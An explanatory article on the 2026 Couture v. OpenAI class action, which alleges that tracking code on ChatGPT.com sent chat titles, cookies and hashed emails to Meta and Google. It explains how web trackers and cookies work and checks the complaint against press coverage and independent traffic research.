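# The claim that ChatGPT's website sent user data to Meta and Google: the May 2026 class action against OpenAI

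## The lawsuit and how the tracking code works

On 13 May 2026 Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user from San Diego, sued OpenAI, the company that runs the chatbot, in the federal court for the Southern District of California. She alleges that OpenAI placed tracking code from Google and from Meta, the owner of Facebook, on the website ChatGPT.com. Tracking code is a script that reports visitors' activity on a website to the company that supplied the script. Couture alleges that the reports from ChatGPT.com contained the topics of users' questions, along with account identifiers and hashed email addresses, and that Meta and Google used this data for advertising.

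The case is *Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, number 3:26-cv-03000. Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI as the only defendant and treats Meta and Google as third parties, meaning companies other than the user and the website's owner. Couture wants to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, a group her lawyers put in the millions. A court would have to approve this before the case could proceed as a class action. She brings four claims. One is under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), the US federal law against intercepting communications. Two are under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), the state's wiretapping and eavesdropping law. The fourth is for invasion of privacy under California's constitution and common law. She asks for $10,000, or $100 a day, for each ECPA violation and at least $5,000 for each CIPA violation. In August,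 OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had consented, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported.

Another Californian, Saje Lim, had sued OpenAI over the same accusation before Couture did. Lim filed on Tuesday 5 May in the Northern District of California, which includes OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Konnath's *OpenAI Accused Of Giving ChatGPT User Info To Meta, Google* (2026), written for the legal news service Law360, reported a suit by a ChatGPT user that evening. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) named Lim the next day and called the case one of the first in federal court over the disclosure of what people type into AI chatbots.

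The same lawyers brought both suits. Top Class Actions (2026), a news site about class actions, lists Philip Fraietta, Max Roberts and Joshua Wilner of Bursor & Fisher as counsel for Lim (case number 3:26-cv-04063), and Couture's complaint lists the same three. The sentences that Top Class Actions quotes from Lim's complaint appear almost word for word in Couture's.

Lim's case seems to have ended on 13 May, the day Couture's began, but the evidence is thin. *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, a Substack post published by p4sc4l and written by ChatGPT-5.5, cites the court's docket for a voluntary dismissal without prejudice on that date. Such a dismissal doesn't settle the facts and leaves the plaintiff free to sue again. Top Class Actions still described Lim's suit as pending on 14 May, but its article may have been a day out of date. If the post reports the docket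 correctly, the firm probably moved its case to another district with another plaintiff, though its reasons are unknown.

Other chatbot companies had already faced similar suits. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* reports that an anonymous plaintiff sued the AI search company Perplexity, along with Meta and Google, over the same kind of code on 31 March and dropped the case on 1 May.

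### From page load to tracking request

Couture's lawyers explain the mechanism in two nearly identical paragraphs, one about Meta's code and one about Google's. (The paragraph about Google refers to "the Pixel", which is Meta's product.) In both, they state that the code works the same way on every site that loads it, so their explanation is a general account of web tracking and any website can illustrate it. An invented shop, Alder Teas, will serve as the example here. Its owner has installed Google Analytics, Google's tracking code for measuring site use.

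1. A visitor clicks on a tea. The browser sends a request to the shop's server for that page.
2. The server returns the page. Among its contents are a few lines of code that the shop's staff copied from Google's instructions.
3. The browser runs those lines, which make it download a longer script from Google, and then runs that script too.
4. The script reads some facts about the page and the visit, and has the browser send them to Google in a second, separate request.

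Nothing on the screen shows the visitor that their browser has also exchanged messages with a second company.

The second request is mostly a list of named fields. For the tea page, it would contain something like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `tid` | G-ALDER01 | The shop's account at Google Analytics |
| `dl` | alderteas.example/shop/sleep-tea | The page address |
| `dt` | Sleep Tea for New Parents, Alder Teas | The page title, as on the browser tab |
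| `en` | page_view | The event, here the viewing of a page |
| `cid` | 1184502937.1777300000 | A number for this browser |

The last value comes from a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser stores for a website's domain and sends back with requests to that domain. The first half of the value is random, and the second half records the time of the browser's first visit, in seconds since 1970. If the visitor puts the tea in a basket, another request follows with `add_to_cart` as the event.

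The Meta Pixel, Meta's tracking code for websites, works in the same way but uses some different labels. Couture's lawyers call it by its older name, the Facebook Pixel. It sends requests to an address on Facebook's domain. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) describes one such request from the complaint, in which the field for the page title is `pmd[title]`.

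None of these fields has to contain anything private. The tea page's title is a little revealing, since a person who looks at sleep tea for new parents probably has a baby at home, but the shop's owner wrote it once for every visitor. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out in a LinkedIn post quoted by PPC Land that an ordinary page's title is static, while ChatGPT's software generates one during the conversation. He supposed that a second call to a language model summarises the user's opening prompt in a few words. He did not know whether that call has instructions to keep health details or names out of the title, which makes a considerable difference to how much a title can reveal.

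The page address matters for a similar reason. Many visitors to a shop's site share one address, but the address on a chatbot's site can be a conversation URL, which is the web address of one particular chat. The `dl` field will then contain that URL.

The tea shop's request goes out when the page loads, but a conversation with ChatGPT continues without the page reloading. Tracking scripts can also send a request when the page's address changes without a reload, or when the site's own code reports an event. PPC Land interprets Couture's allegation to mean that the transmissions took place as the user entered a query, not when the page first loaded.

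Bursor & Fisher writes that the code makes the browser "duplicate" the user's communication and transmit the copy to Meta or Google. This is a fair description of the tea shop example, because the first request contains little more than the page address, and the second request repeats that address. It fits a chatbot less well, because the text the user types goes to the site's owner in a separate request. A tracking script that reads only the page's address and title does not copy that text, so the third party receives only what the address and title reveal about it. A script could also be set up to read the text itself. Determining which happened on ChatGPT.com would require examining the particular requests sent from the site.

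Every major browser has developer tools that list each request the browser sends, with its fields and cookies. A recording of these requests is called a traffic capture, and Couture's lawyers rely on captures of this kind. A capture can prove that a browser sent something, but it does not include data that a website's owner sends to a third party from its own servers. Meta offers code for servers as well as for websites and apps, so an empty capture does not prove that the owner shared nothing.

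### Cookies and the domains that set them

A topic is of limited use to an advertiser unless it can be linked to a person, and cookies are the main way to make that link.

When a person logs in to a website, the server usually gives their browser a cookie. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, so the person does not have to enter a password on each page. Anyone who gets hold of the cookie can often act as that person, so browsers send a cookie only to the domain that set it. Otherwise, the tea shop could collect its customers' login cookies for their banks.

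The rule stops Alder Teas from reading a visitor's Facebook cookies, but Facebook can still receive them. When the Meta Pixel on the tea page has the browser send a request to Facebook's domain, the browser attaches the cookies that Facebook set earlier, as it would with any other request to Facebook. Cookies sent this way are called third-party cookies. The term depends on the situation, so the same Facebook cookie is a first-party cookie while the visitor is on Facebook and a third-party cookie when a page on another site triggers the request.

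Bursor & Fisher singles out three cookies on Meta's side:

- `c_user` contains the person's Facebook ID, the lasting number that Facebook assigns to each account, in unencrypted form. It lasts 90 days if the person has chosen to stay logged in and otherwise disappears when the browser closes.
- `fr` contains an encrypted Facebook ID and an identifier for the browser. It also lasts 90 days, and the browser may go on sending it after the person has logged out.
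- `_fbp` identifies the browser. It belongs to the domain of the site that the person is visiting, so on the tea page it is a first-party cookie.

The lawyers rely on old sources for some of these details, citing an Irish regulator's 2012 audit of Facebook for the contents of `fr` and a 2019 blog post for how long `c_user` lasts.

The third cookie, `_fbp`, belongs to the tea shop's domain, so the browser will not attach it to a request to Facebook. But Meta's script runs inside the shop's page and has the same access to the shop's cookies as the shop's own scripts. It can create the cookie there, read it later, and write its value into one of the fields of the request. Google Analytics does the same with its `_ga` cookie, which is where the browser number in the table above came from. A cookie of this kind has a different value on each site. By itself, Meta can use it to recognize a browser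 that has been to Alder Teas before, but not to identify whose browser it is. To link the browser to a name, Meta needs something else, such as `c_user` or an email address.

That is why Couture's lawyers mention that she routinely used Facebook, and stayed logged in to Google, in the same browser she used for ChatGPT. Otherwise, the browser might not have had the identifying cookies to send.

Whether Meta receives a Facebook ID also depends on the browser, which is not named in the complaint. Apple's Safari has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020. Since 2022, Mozilla's Firefox has kept a separate store of cookies for each website, so a cookie from a visit to Facebook is not available to a Facebook request from another site. Google spent years preparing to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most widely used browser, but dropped the plan in April 2025, leaving Chrome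 to accept them in ordinary use unless the user changes the settings. If two people logged in to Facebook opened the same page with default settings, one in Chrome and the other in Safari or Firefox, only the Chrome user would send Meta a Facebook ID. Both would send the page title unless a blocker stopped the request. This also affects the size of the proposed class, since users of ChatGPT.com and users whose Facebook ID went to Meta are different groups.

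### How two companies match a hashed email

Companies can use email addresses to track people across websites in browsers that block third-party cookies. They usually send a hashed email, which is the address turned into a fixed, unreadable string of characters. A company that already knows the address can match it to the string.

The usual method is a public formula called SHA-256. It turns any text into 64 characters, always the same 64 for the same text, and can't practically be reversed. Suppose a customer logs in to Alder Teas and types "Test@Example.com". The script first removes stray spaces and changes capital letters to lowercase, because changing even one character would produce a very different result. It then hashes "test@example.com" and gets a string that begins with 973dfe463ec8 and ends with 4e813b. The shop's page sends this string to Google.

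Google also has a customer who once opened an account with that address. It can run the same formula over all the addresses it holds and keep the results in a list. When the shop's string arrives, Google finds the same string, beginning 973dfe463ec8, next to an account in its list. It then knows who has just logged in to the tea shop, although neither company has sent the other a readable address.

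A company that doesn't have the address learns much less. It can't turn the string back into "test@example.com", but it can hash guesses and check whether they match, and it can tell when two websites send the same string.

Bursor & Fisher says the `em` field in the data is the hashed email address that Google receives when a ChatGPT user creates an account or logs in. The firm writes that Google can "decrypt" it, which is wrong because a hash is not an encrypted message and has no key. p4sc4l makes the same correction to Lim's complaint. I doubt the mistake matters much to the substance, since Google can still identify any address it already has by matching hashes, and it has a great many addresses.

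The complaint cites a 2024 post in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also said that hashes can still identify users and that companies should not describe hashed data as anonymous.

### What the tools collect by default

Some of this happens as soon as a site's owner installs the code, and some requires a further decision. The difference matters because the case is about what OpenAI did on purpose. Bursor & Fisher quotes Meta's and Google's help pages at length on this, but it lists its last visit to several of the Meta pages as December 2023.

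| Tool | Automatic after installation | Needs a step by the site's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Pixel | Page visits, page address, page metadata | Further events from Meta's menu, such as purchases; events of the owner's own design; audiences for advertising |
| Google Analytics | Page views, page address, page title, browser number from the `_ga` cookie, rough location | User-ID; hashed contact details; Google signals; links to Google's advertising products |

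With Meta's tools, a website's owner can build a "Custom Audience" of people who have visited the site and show them advertisements on Facebook, or build a "Lookalike Audience" of other people who resemble those visitors. An optional Meta setting called advanced matching adds hashed contact details to the Pixel's requests.

A User-ID is a code of up to 256 characters that the site's owner assigns to each user, typically at login, so that Google Analytics can recognise the same person on a phone and a laptop. Google uses hashed contact details, which it calls user-provided data, to match visitors with other data it holds. The Google signals feature associates visits with the Google accounts of people who have signed in, which lets the site's owner advertise to past visitors across their devices (Google calls this remarketing). The help page that the lawyers cite for this feature is titled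 "Activate Google signals", and PPC Land likewise describes it as opt-in.

Much of the complaint's material on Google Analytics lists what the product can do, which doesn't show that OpenAI had turned on every feature. For instance, the complaint refers to "Google Signal cookies" in requests from ChatGPT.com, including one that contains a Google profile ID. But a browser that accepts third-party cookies will attach Google's login cookies to requests to Google's main domain whether or not the site's owner has activated Google signals. The cookies therefore show that Google could have recognised the user, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI had activated Google signals.

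The hashed email is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because the basic version of Google Analytics does not send one. Someone would have had to turn on the collection of contact details or write code to supply them. Sending page titles requires no such step, because both tools collect information about the page unless the owner prevents it. A company could install the tools to measure its advertising without thinking about titles and still send out the topic of every conversation whose title appeared on the browser tab.

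## What the complaint says was sent to Meta and Google

Couture's complaint illustrates its central allegation with one chat. A user types "Who won the Superbowl in 2005?" into ChatGPT, a title for the chat appears on the browser tab, and the Meta Pixel sends that title to Meta along with cookies that contain the user's Facebook ID. The complaint uses the same chat for its allegations about Google and gives no other example of a topic leaving ChatGPT.com.

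### The Super Bowl question

Meta received a short label that ChatGPT's software wrote for the chat, not the user's exact question. PPC Land (2026), which described the complaint's screenshots the day after the filing, gives the title as "Super Bowl 2005 Winner". The user had typed "Superbowl" as one word and asked "who won" rather than using the word "winner". Bursor & Fisher's statement that the question "becomes the header value for the users' browser tab" is therefore not quite accurate.

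A chat title can capture almost all of a six-word question. The title of a longer message could omit nearly everything, or it could keep the most sensitive detail. Suppose someone writes three paragraphs about a recent epilepsy diagnosis, a job that involves driving, and a manager who doesn't know yet. ChatGPT might title the chat "Disclosing Epilepsy at Work", which reveals the diagnosis, or "Workplace Advice", which reveals very little. Both titles are hypothetical. The complaint includes no real title from a chat on a medical, legal or financial subject, although its opening pages are about such questions.

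The lawyers don't name the field that carried the topic to Meta, but it is visible in the screenshot. PPC Land identifies it as `pmd[title]` (`pmd` is probably short for "page metadata"), in a request that also contained the `c_user` and `fr` cookies. The request to Google had the same title in `dt`, the usual Google Analytics field for a page title. Both tools collect page titles by default, so the example isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI chose to send topics.

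Bursor & Fisher calls the transmission to Meta "simultaneous" with the question. If a language model writes the title, the transmission must come slightly later, perhaps by only a second or two, because the question has to reach OpenAI before a model can summarise it. The lawyers may mean that everything happens while the user is still on the page. But the delay would mean that the browser is sending Meta something OpenAI's software produced in response to the user's message, rather than copying the message as it goes out.

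The lawyers also write as though every query led to a disclosure. If the title depends mainly on the opening prompt, as Zweifel-Keegan supposed in the post that PPC Land quoted, a chat that begins with a request for a soup recipe could still have a title about soup when the user asks about a miscarriage twenty messages later. A chat with only one question can't show whether the Pixel sends the title once, with each message, or only when it changes.

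The example doesn't include ChatGPT's answer either. The title doesn't mention the New England Patriots, who won. In one passage, Bursor & Fisher refers to communications "to/from" users, which would include answers, but none of the items the firm identifies in the traffic contains any part of a reply.

### Each item and its recipient

The table below lists what Bursor & Fisher alleges that each company received. The names of the two title fields come from the screenshots.

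| Item | Recipient | What carries it | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query topic | Meta | Page title, in `pmd[title]` | No one, unless the title contains a name |
| Facebook ID | Meta | `c_user` cookie | The owner of the Facebook account logged in on that browser |
| Encrypted Facebook ID and browser identifier | Meta | `fr` cookie | The owner of the Facebook account, even after logging out |
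| Browser number | Meta | `_fbp` cookie | A browser, and a person only if Meta can link it to an account |
| Query topic | Google | Page title, in `dt` | No one, unless the title contains a name |
| Hashed email | Google | `em` field | Anyone whose email address Google already has |
| Google profile ID | Google | Secure-3PSID cookie | The owner of the Google account logged in on that browser |
| "Several other Google Signal cookies" | Google | Cookies without names in the text | Not stated |
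| "User IDs" | Google | Not stated | Unclear |

The hashed email appears only on Google's side. The lawyers don't allege that Meta received an email address in any form.

OpenAI couldn't read `c_user`, `fr` or Secure-3PSID, which browsers send only to Facebook or Google. The lawyers are using shorthand when they write that OpenAI "transmits the Secure-3PSID cookie". OpenAI's side supplied the title and, if the allegation is correct, the email address that was hashed. Facebook already knows its users' Facebook IDs, and "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" could be anyone's question, so the harm Couture alleges comes from Facebook receiving the ID and the title together.

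The Facebook ID went to Meta, the company that assigned it, so one of the complaint's arguments is beside the point. Bursor & Fisher stresses that any ordinary person who obtains the number can look up the profile it belongs to, which would matter if OpenAI had given the number to a stranger. American courts do ask what an ordinary person could work out in some cases about video-viewing records, and the passage may come from a complaint in such a case.

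The evidence that `_fbp` was sent is weaker than the evidence for the other Meta cookies. The lawyers allege that OpenAI "utilized" it for every visitor and say they will show that it was sent with the data about users' activity. But they list only `c_user` and `fr` in the Super Bowl request. PPC Land's first article names the same two in that request. A later PPC Land article includes `_fbp`, as does Cyber Security News' *OpenAI Hit with Class-Action Privacy Lawsuit for Sharing ChatGPT Data* in its account of the requests.

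It is also harder to tell whether Google received the topic and the person's identity together. According to the complaint's text, the hashed email goes to Google when a user creates an account or logs in, and the topic goes when the user enters a query. The lawyers never state that a single request contained both. The later PPC Land article describes a screenshot in which the hashed email is sent with a session ID and the title of the active chat. Cyber Security News describes the hashed email alongside cookies such as Secure-3PSID and doesn't mention a title, so the two outlets may be describing different screenshots. If the hash and the title were in the same request, Google could have connected the topic to an account immediately. If they weren't, Google would have needed a shared value, such as the browser number or the session ID, to join them. Google could easily do that, but Couture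 would have to prove it as well.

PPC Land describes one of the Google requests as a Google Ads conversion call, which advertisers use to tell Google that someone has done what an advertisement was meant to achieve, such as opening an account. The complaint attributes everything sent to Google to Google Analytics and contains pages on how that product can connect with Google's advertising business. The lawyers seem not to have noticed that a conversion call from ChatGPT.com is much more direct evidence that OpenAI had made such a connection. However, the call suggests that OpenAI was measuring its own advertising, and does not establish that anyone chose advertisements by topic.

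The later PPC Land article adds the conversation URL to the list of what Google received. The lawyers don't mention the URL in their own paragraphs about the ChatGPT traffic, so it presumably also comes from a screenshot.

The complaint uses the term "User IDs" in the heading of the Google passage but not in the paragraphs under it. The term may just mean the Google profile ID. It could also mean the User-ID feature of Google Analytics, which lets a site's owner assign a code to each account. That would be a separate and deliberate disclosure, because OpenAI would have had to create the codes and supply them. Nothing in the text suggests that the lawyers saw such a code in the traffic.

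The complaint's clearest technical mistake is in paragraph 68, which says Google can "decrypt" hashed emails. Google can only match them, and paragraph 47 of the complaint quotes a Google help page that correctly describes contact details being "matched with other Google data". Paragraph 68 also calls Google "the entity that creates the hash". That could be true if Google's script hashed the address inside the user's browser, in which case Google's code would have briefly handled the readable address. But a site's owner can also hash the address first and send Google the result, and the lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, don't explain how they know which happened.

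### Visitors who were not logged in to Facebook

The Super Bowl request came from a browser that was logged in to Facebook. Bursor & Fisher alleges that the Pixel also worked for visitors who weren't logged in, but with fewer cookies, which changes what Meta could do with the topic.

When someone has recently logged out of Facebook, their browser no longer sends `c_user`, but it does send "a smaller set of cookies", including `fr`. The Facebook ID in `fr` is encrypted, which would stop an outsider from reading it but makes little difference when the recipient is Meta. The cookie lasts 90 days, and by the lawyers' account that period restarts whenever the person logs back in. Someone who logged in on 1 February, logged out the same day and didn't log in again would still send the encrypted ID with a question asked in April, but not with one asked in late May.

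The complaint says that people who never had a Facebook account send "an even smaller set of cookies". The only one it names is `_fbp`, which it alleges was present for everyone. With `_fbp`, Meta could tell that the same browser was used to ask about the Super Bowl on Tuesday and bankruptcy on Friday, but it would have no Facebook account to add this to. The complaint says Facebook used the cookie to identify "a browser and a user", but doesn't explain how it would identify someone who had never registered with Facebook.

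The firm's allegation that a Facebook ID accompanies the data "each time" Meta intercepts it is too broad. By the firm's own description, the ID is sent only if the person is logged in to Facebook or logged out fairly recently, and only if their browser allows Facebook's cookies.

The lawyers offer no similar breakdown for Google. Secure-3PSID would presumably be useful only while the browser was logged in to Google, but Google could recognise a hashed email address from an old account even if the person was logged out or their browser blocked third-party cookies. If someone uses ChatGPT without logging in, there is no email address to hash. The allegation concerns the website, so it doesn't cover people who use only the ChatGPT phone app.

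These differences complicate the complaint's opening description of the case as one for all US residents who have entered queries into ChatGPT.com. The formal class definition, much later in the complaint, covers only people whose communications and personally identifiable information both went to third parties. A visitor with no Facebook account, Google account or ChatGPT login fits the opening description but may not fit the formal definition, even if the Pixel sent every title that appeared on that person's browser tab.

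### What the screenshots record

According to PPC Land, the conversion call to Google went out on Tuesday 28 April 2026 at 18:17:19, and the request that sent the Super Bowl title to Meta followed 44 seconds later, at 18:18:03. That timing would fit a short test in which someone opened the site, perhaps logged in, and asked a question.

Both times are in Eastern Daylight Time. Couture lives in San Diego, three hours behind, while Philip Fraietta, the lawyer who signed the complaint, has his office in New York State. Someone at Bursor & Fisher, or an investigator working for the firm, probably made the recording, so the Super Bowl question was probably not Couture's. That would not be improper, since the complaint's first paragraph states that everything beyond her own circumstances rests on "information and belief" and on the lawyers' investigation. The recording is dated a week before the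 same firm sued on behalf of Saje Lim, so it existed before either lawsuit.

Neither the complaint's text nor PPC Land's description of the screenshots specifies the browser, the type of ChatGPT account, or how the tester responded to any cookie notice.

Facebook's cookies accompanied the request, so the browser must have allowed third-party cookies. That suggests Chrome or a similar browser rather than Safari or Firefox with their default settings.

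The type of account could matter because a website's owner can load tracking code for only some visitors, and OpenAI might treat free users, paying users and business customers differently. The hashed email suggests that the tester logged in with an email address, but it doesn't show what kind of account it was.

The most important missing detail is whether the tester accepted or refused tracking. A request sent after the tester had refused would be very damaging to OpenAI, while the same request would be much less surprising if the tester had clicked "accept". PPC Land mentions a suit against the retailer Ace Hardware in which the plaintiff alleges that tracking continued after users had rejected all non-essential cookies. Couture's lawyers don't allege this. They state that she and the other users never consented, but they don't describe any notice or what anyone clicked.

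The recording also covers a very short time. Bursor & Fisher alleges conduct throughout 2025 and 2026 but gives no date on which OpenAI installed either tool, and leaves the "class period" undefined. A request from one evening in April 2026 is weaker evidence about January 2025 than about that evening, because companies often add, remove and reconfigure tracking code. OpenAI's records would be better evidence about the earlier months than any number of later tests.

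### Product descriptions and borrowed wording

In the complaint's factual section, Bursor & Fisher devotes 40 numbered paragraphs to Meta's and Google's products and 12 to what happened at ChatGPT.com. Two of those 12 describe web tracking in terms that would apply to any site, and two more cover what Meta and Google do with data once they have it.

In the 40 paragraphs, the lawyers do claim that OpenAI chose to install the Pixel, used the `_fbp` cookie, and gave information to Google Analytics for marketing, advertising and analytics. The rest of the text describes what customers can do with these products. For instance, Google Analytics can estimate a visitor's general location from part of an IP address, and can accept hashed phone numbers, names and postal addresses. The lawyers don't report finding a phone number or a postal address in the traffic from ChatGPT.com.

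The complaint mentions IP addresses, device IDs and the _ga cookie only in its explanation of how Google Analytics works. Bateman (2026), a privacy lawyer writing for a company that sells tracking audits, presents them as data OpenAI allegedly sent. In *OpenAI targeted in CIPA lawsuit over sharing sensitive ChatGPT queries with advertisers*, he writes that Google Analytics allegedly "intercepted IP addresses, device IDs, the _ga cookie" as well as the hashed email and Secure-3PSID. Google would have received an IP address in any case, because every request on the internet contains one. Bateman also writes that Meta allegedly used the data to build Custom Audiences. The complaint describes how advertisers can build these audiences but doesn't identify one that OpenAI built.

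The complaint directly alleges that Meta and Google each receive the requests, "immediately" view the information, and add it to datasets for targeting advertisements. A recording made in a browser couldn't confirm this, since it stops when the data leaves the browser. The complaint doesn't describe an advertisement that resulted from a ChatGPT topic, or an advertiser who was able to select people by topic. This may reflect the plaintiffs' lack of access to evidence more than a weakness in their claim, because Meta and Google hold the records that would settle the question, and a plaintiff usually can't demand records until a case is under way.

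Some of the text seems to come from earlier lawsuits over health websites. Bursor & Fisher writes that the Pixel lets other advertisers reach users "relating to the conditions" about which they took action on OpenAI's site, which is a strange way to refer to questions for a chatbot. Later the firm calls the intrusion serious because it involved "patients' private communications" and claims an interest in "protected health information". It also begins a sentence about eavesdropping with an out-of-place reference to California's medical confidentiality law. Another passage accuses OpenAI of selling data to "dozens of parties", although the complaint names two recipients and alleges no sale to either. p4sc4l noticed similar leftovers in Lim's complaint.

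Couture's evidence of what OpenAI did consists of the screenshots and the few paragraphs around them. Paragraphs that would fit a hospital's website equally well aren't evidence of what OpenAI did. Lawyers often reuse text, though, and a stray reference to patients doesn't make a screenshot false.

### What Couture alleges about herself

The complaint has only a few sentences on Couture's own use of ChatGPT. She visited the website throughout 2025 and 2026 and entered queries about her health, her finances and other private matters. She has had Facebook and Google accounts for several years. On her computer, she routinely opens Facebook and is routinely logged in to Google in the same browser she used for ChatGPT.

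Her lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, allege in general terms that OpenAI helped Meta and Google to intercept her communications "pursuant to the systematic process described herein". They reason that the site sent Meta and Google the topics of people's questions, and so sent the topics of hers too. That inference is reasonable if the site behaved the same way for everyone, but the complaint doesn't quote any of her questions or the titles that ChatGPT gave them, and it includes no recording from her browser.

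The allegations also fit her less closely on some points than on others. Her Google login fits the claim about Secure-3PSID well. The lawyers state that she uses Facebook in the same browser, but they don't explicitly state that she was logged in when she asked ChatGPT about her health. PPC Land nevertheless reported that she "remained logged into Facebook and Google while using ChatGPT". The lawyers also don't state that she had a ChatGPT account. Without one, she would have had no reason to enter the email address that Google allegedly received as a hash.

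None of this is unusual for a first complaint, and a plaintiff suing over the exposure of her medical questions has an obvious reason not to print them in a public document. But her case depends on the titles of her own chats having revealed something, and "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" doesn't show what those titles contained. Her lawyers have since amended the complaint, which now quotes OpenAI's figures on how many people consult ChatGPT about health and money, according to Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*. Those figures make it more plausible that sensitive titles were common, but they don't show what was in hers.

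### Topics, queries and conversations

In the headings above its evidence, Bursor & Fisher alleges that OpenAI disclosed "query topics", but the text underneath is less precise. There the firm alleges that when users enter queries, OpenAI "discloses that information", which could mean the topic or the whole query. Elsewhere it refers to "communications" and to extra data that "transcribes the communication's content". Its most careful wording is in one of the CIPA claims, where it alleges that OpenAI wanted Meta and Google to learn "some meaning" of what users asked. The Super Bowl example supports that allegation, because the title shows roughly what the user asked. It doesn't support the claim about transcription, because it doesn't include the user's actual words.

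The lawyers may not need to claim that full conversations were sent. The ECPA counts any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication as part of its contents, so they can argue that the topic alone is enough. But for a user who wants to know what Meta has, a four-word title is very different from an hour of conversation.

Much of the press coverage blurred the difference between conversations and their topics. Republic World's *OpenAI Sued for Allegedly Sharing User Data from ChatGPT With Google, Meta* first reports that the code allegedly transmitted "users' private conversations", then says "chat topics" in the next paragraph. Cyber Security News begins with "highly sensitive chatbot conversations" but gives the browser tab title as its example. *OpenAI Accused of Handing Over Your Intimate Personal Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) refers to "user chat queries"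 directly above an embedded post in which the lawyer Rob Freund writes "chat query topics". Freund's post misleadingly lists topics, user IDs and email addresses as going to "Google and Meta", which reads as though Meta received the email addresses too.

News coverage changed the wording of Lim's earlier complaint in the same way. Bloomberg Law reported that the code allegedly transmitted users' "queries". Top Class Actions (2026) began with "queries entered into its ChatGPT service" and only later reported that the allegation was about query topics.

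The reports that mention conversations are probably not all independent. Republic World and Cyber Security News both write that OpenAI "quietly" wired its site with the two tools and turned sensitive conversations into tracking data that could make money. Their wording is nearly identical and doesn't appear in the complaint, so one probably drew on the other or both used the same source. Republic World also gives the $5,000 that Couture seeks for each CIPA violation as 5,000 rupees, a far smaller sum.

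Other outlets stayed closer to the complaint. MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* has "queries" in the headline but describes the data as information about users' interactions, and mostly quotes the complaint. The Deep Dive's *Class Action Accuses OpenAI of Routing ChatGPT Queries to Meta and Google* correctly reports that the topic and the Facebook ID went to Meta. However, it says, without "allegedly", that this happened "every time a user typed a query", when the lawyers' evidence is one query on one evening.

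OpenAI's lawyers have also used the broader language. In August they argued that the company's policies tell users that information about their use of ChatGPT, "including their prompts", may go to third parties, MediaPost reported. The lawyers were arguing about what users had agreed to, not admitting that Meta or Google received any prompts.

The item that Couture's lawyers identify in the request to Meta is a page title, and its spelling of "Super Bowl" doesn't match the user's. Bateman departs furthest from this evidence when he says that the data sent to Meta reportedly included "the query text". The Pixel could have obtained that text only by reading the box where the user types or by receiving it from OpenAI. Bateman is right to warn website owners that tracking code can sometimes capture what users type.

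## What the IMDEA Networks researchers recorded on ChatGPT

On 4 May 2026, nine days before Couture sued, researchers at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, published results from traffic captures of ChatGPT. They found that Google Analytics received the titles and URLs of some users' chats. They saw nothing go to Meta. This supports Couture's claim that query topics went to Google, but not her claim that topics and Facebook IDs went to Meta.

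The researchers' web page, LeakyLM, also covers Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Perplexity. The results for the four chatbots differ so much that general statements about them often don't hold for ChatGPT.

### How the researchers tested

The project began when the researchers noticed trackers in the traffic from Perplexity and Grok. They then tested all four chatbots, varying whether the user was logged in, which cookies the user accepted, whether the account was free or paid, and whether a private mode was on. They left out Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini because their companies also run trackers, which makes it harder to say who counts as a third party.

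Couture's lawyers, by contrast, recorded one short session and didn't describe its conditions. Varying the conditions shows which of them control a request. On Claude, for example, the researchers saw Meta's `_fbp` cookie when they accepted non-essential cookies but not when they refused them.

Cornelißen (2026) writes in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that the team reported its findings to data protection authorities on 13 April and published the web page on 4 May. The project's timeline lists systematic testing between Perplexity's removal of Meta's code on 3 April and the report to the authorities. If the entries are in chronological order, the team had at most ten days of systematic results when it first reported them, though it may have continued testing until May. The researchers call their findings preliminary and don't give the number of accounts or sessions behind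 each result.

Bursor & Fisher recorded the Super Bowl chat on 28 April, before the researchers had published anything, so the two sets of captures are probably independent. This makes their agreement about Google stronger evidence.

### What Google Analytics received

Google Analytics is the only recipient the researchers list for ChatGPT. It received the full conversation URL in the `dl` field and the page title, which named the chat's topic, in the `dt` field. The tea shop's page used the same fields for a product address and a product name. If a user's chat had the title "Disclosing Epilepsy at Work", Google would have received that title and the chat's URL.

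The researchers saw this only for people logged in to a free account, not for guests or paying subscribers. They don't suggest a reason. OpenAI may have loaded Google's code only for free users, or may have loaded it for everyone and kept titles out of some requests.

The restriction matters for Couture because her lawyers don't state that she had a ChatGPT account. If the site treated American users as it treated the researchers, Google received her topics only while she was logged in to a free account. Google also would not have received topics from guests or subscribers, although the complaint's opening description of the case includes both groups.

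The request went out whether the researchers accepted or rejected cookies. This fills part of a gap in the complaint, since Couture's lawyers don't say what their tester clicked. A user who had read the notice and chosen "reject" could reasonably have expected the topics of their chats not to reach Google's analytics service.

Google could still have learned less about people who refused. Website owners can use a Google setting called consent mode, which lets Google's code keep sending requests after a refusal but stops it from reading or writing cookies. Google would then receive the title and the URL without the lasting browser number from the `_ga` cookie. The researchers don't report whether ChatGPT.com used this setting, or whether the requests they recorded included the browser number.

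They also write that the transmission happened "on page load". That fits opening an old chat, which already has a title. A new chat doesn't have one when the page first loads, so either the request came a little later or the phrase loosely covers the moment when the page's address changes to that of the new chat. If reopening a chat triggered the request, a user who returned to a conversation about a diagnosis five times could have sent Google its title five times.

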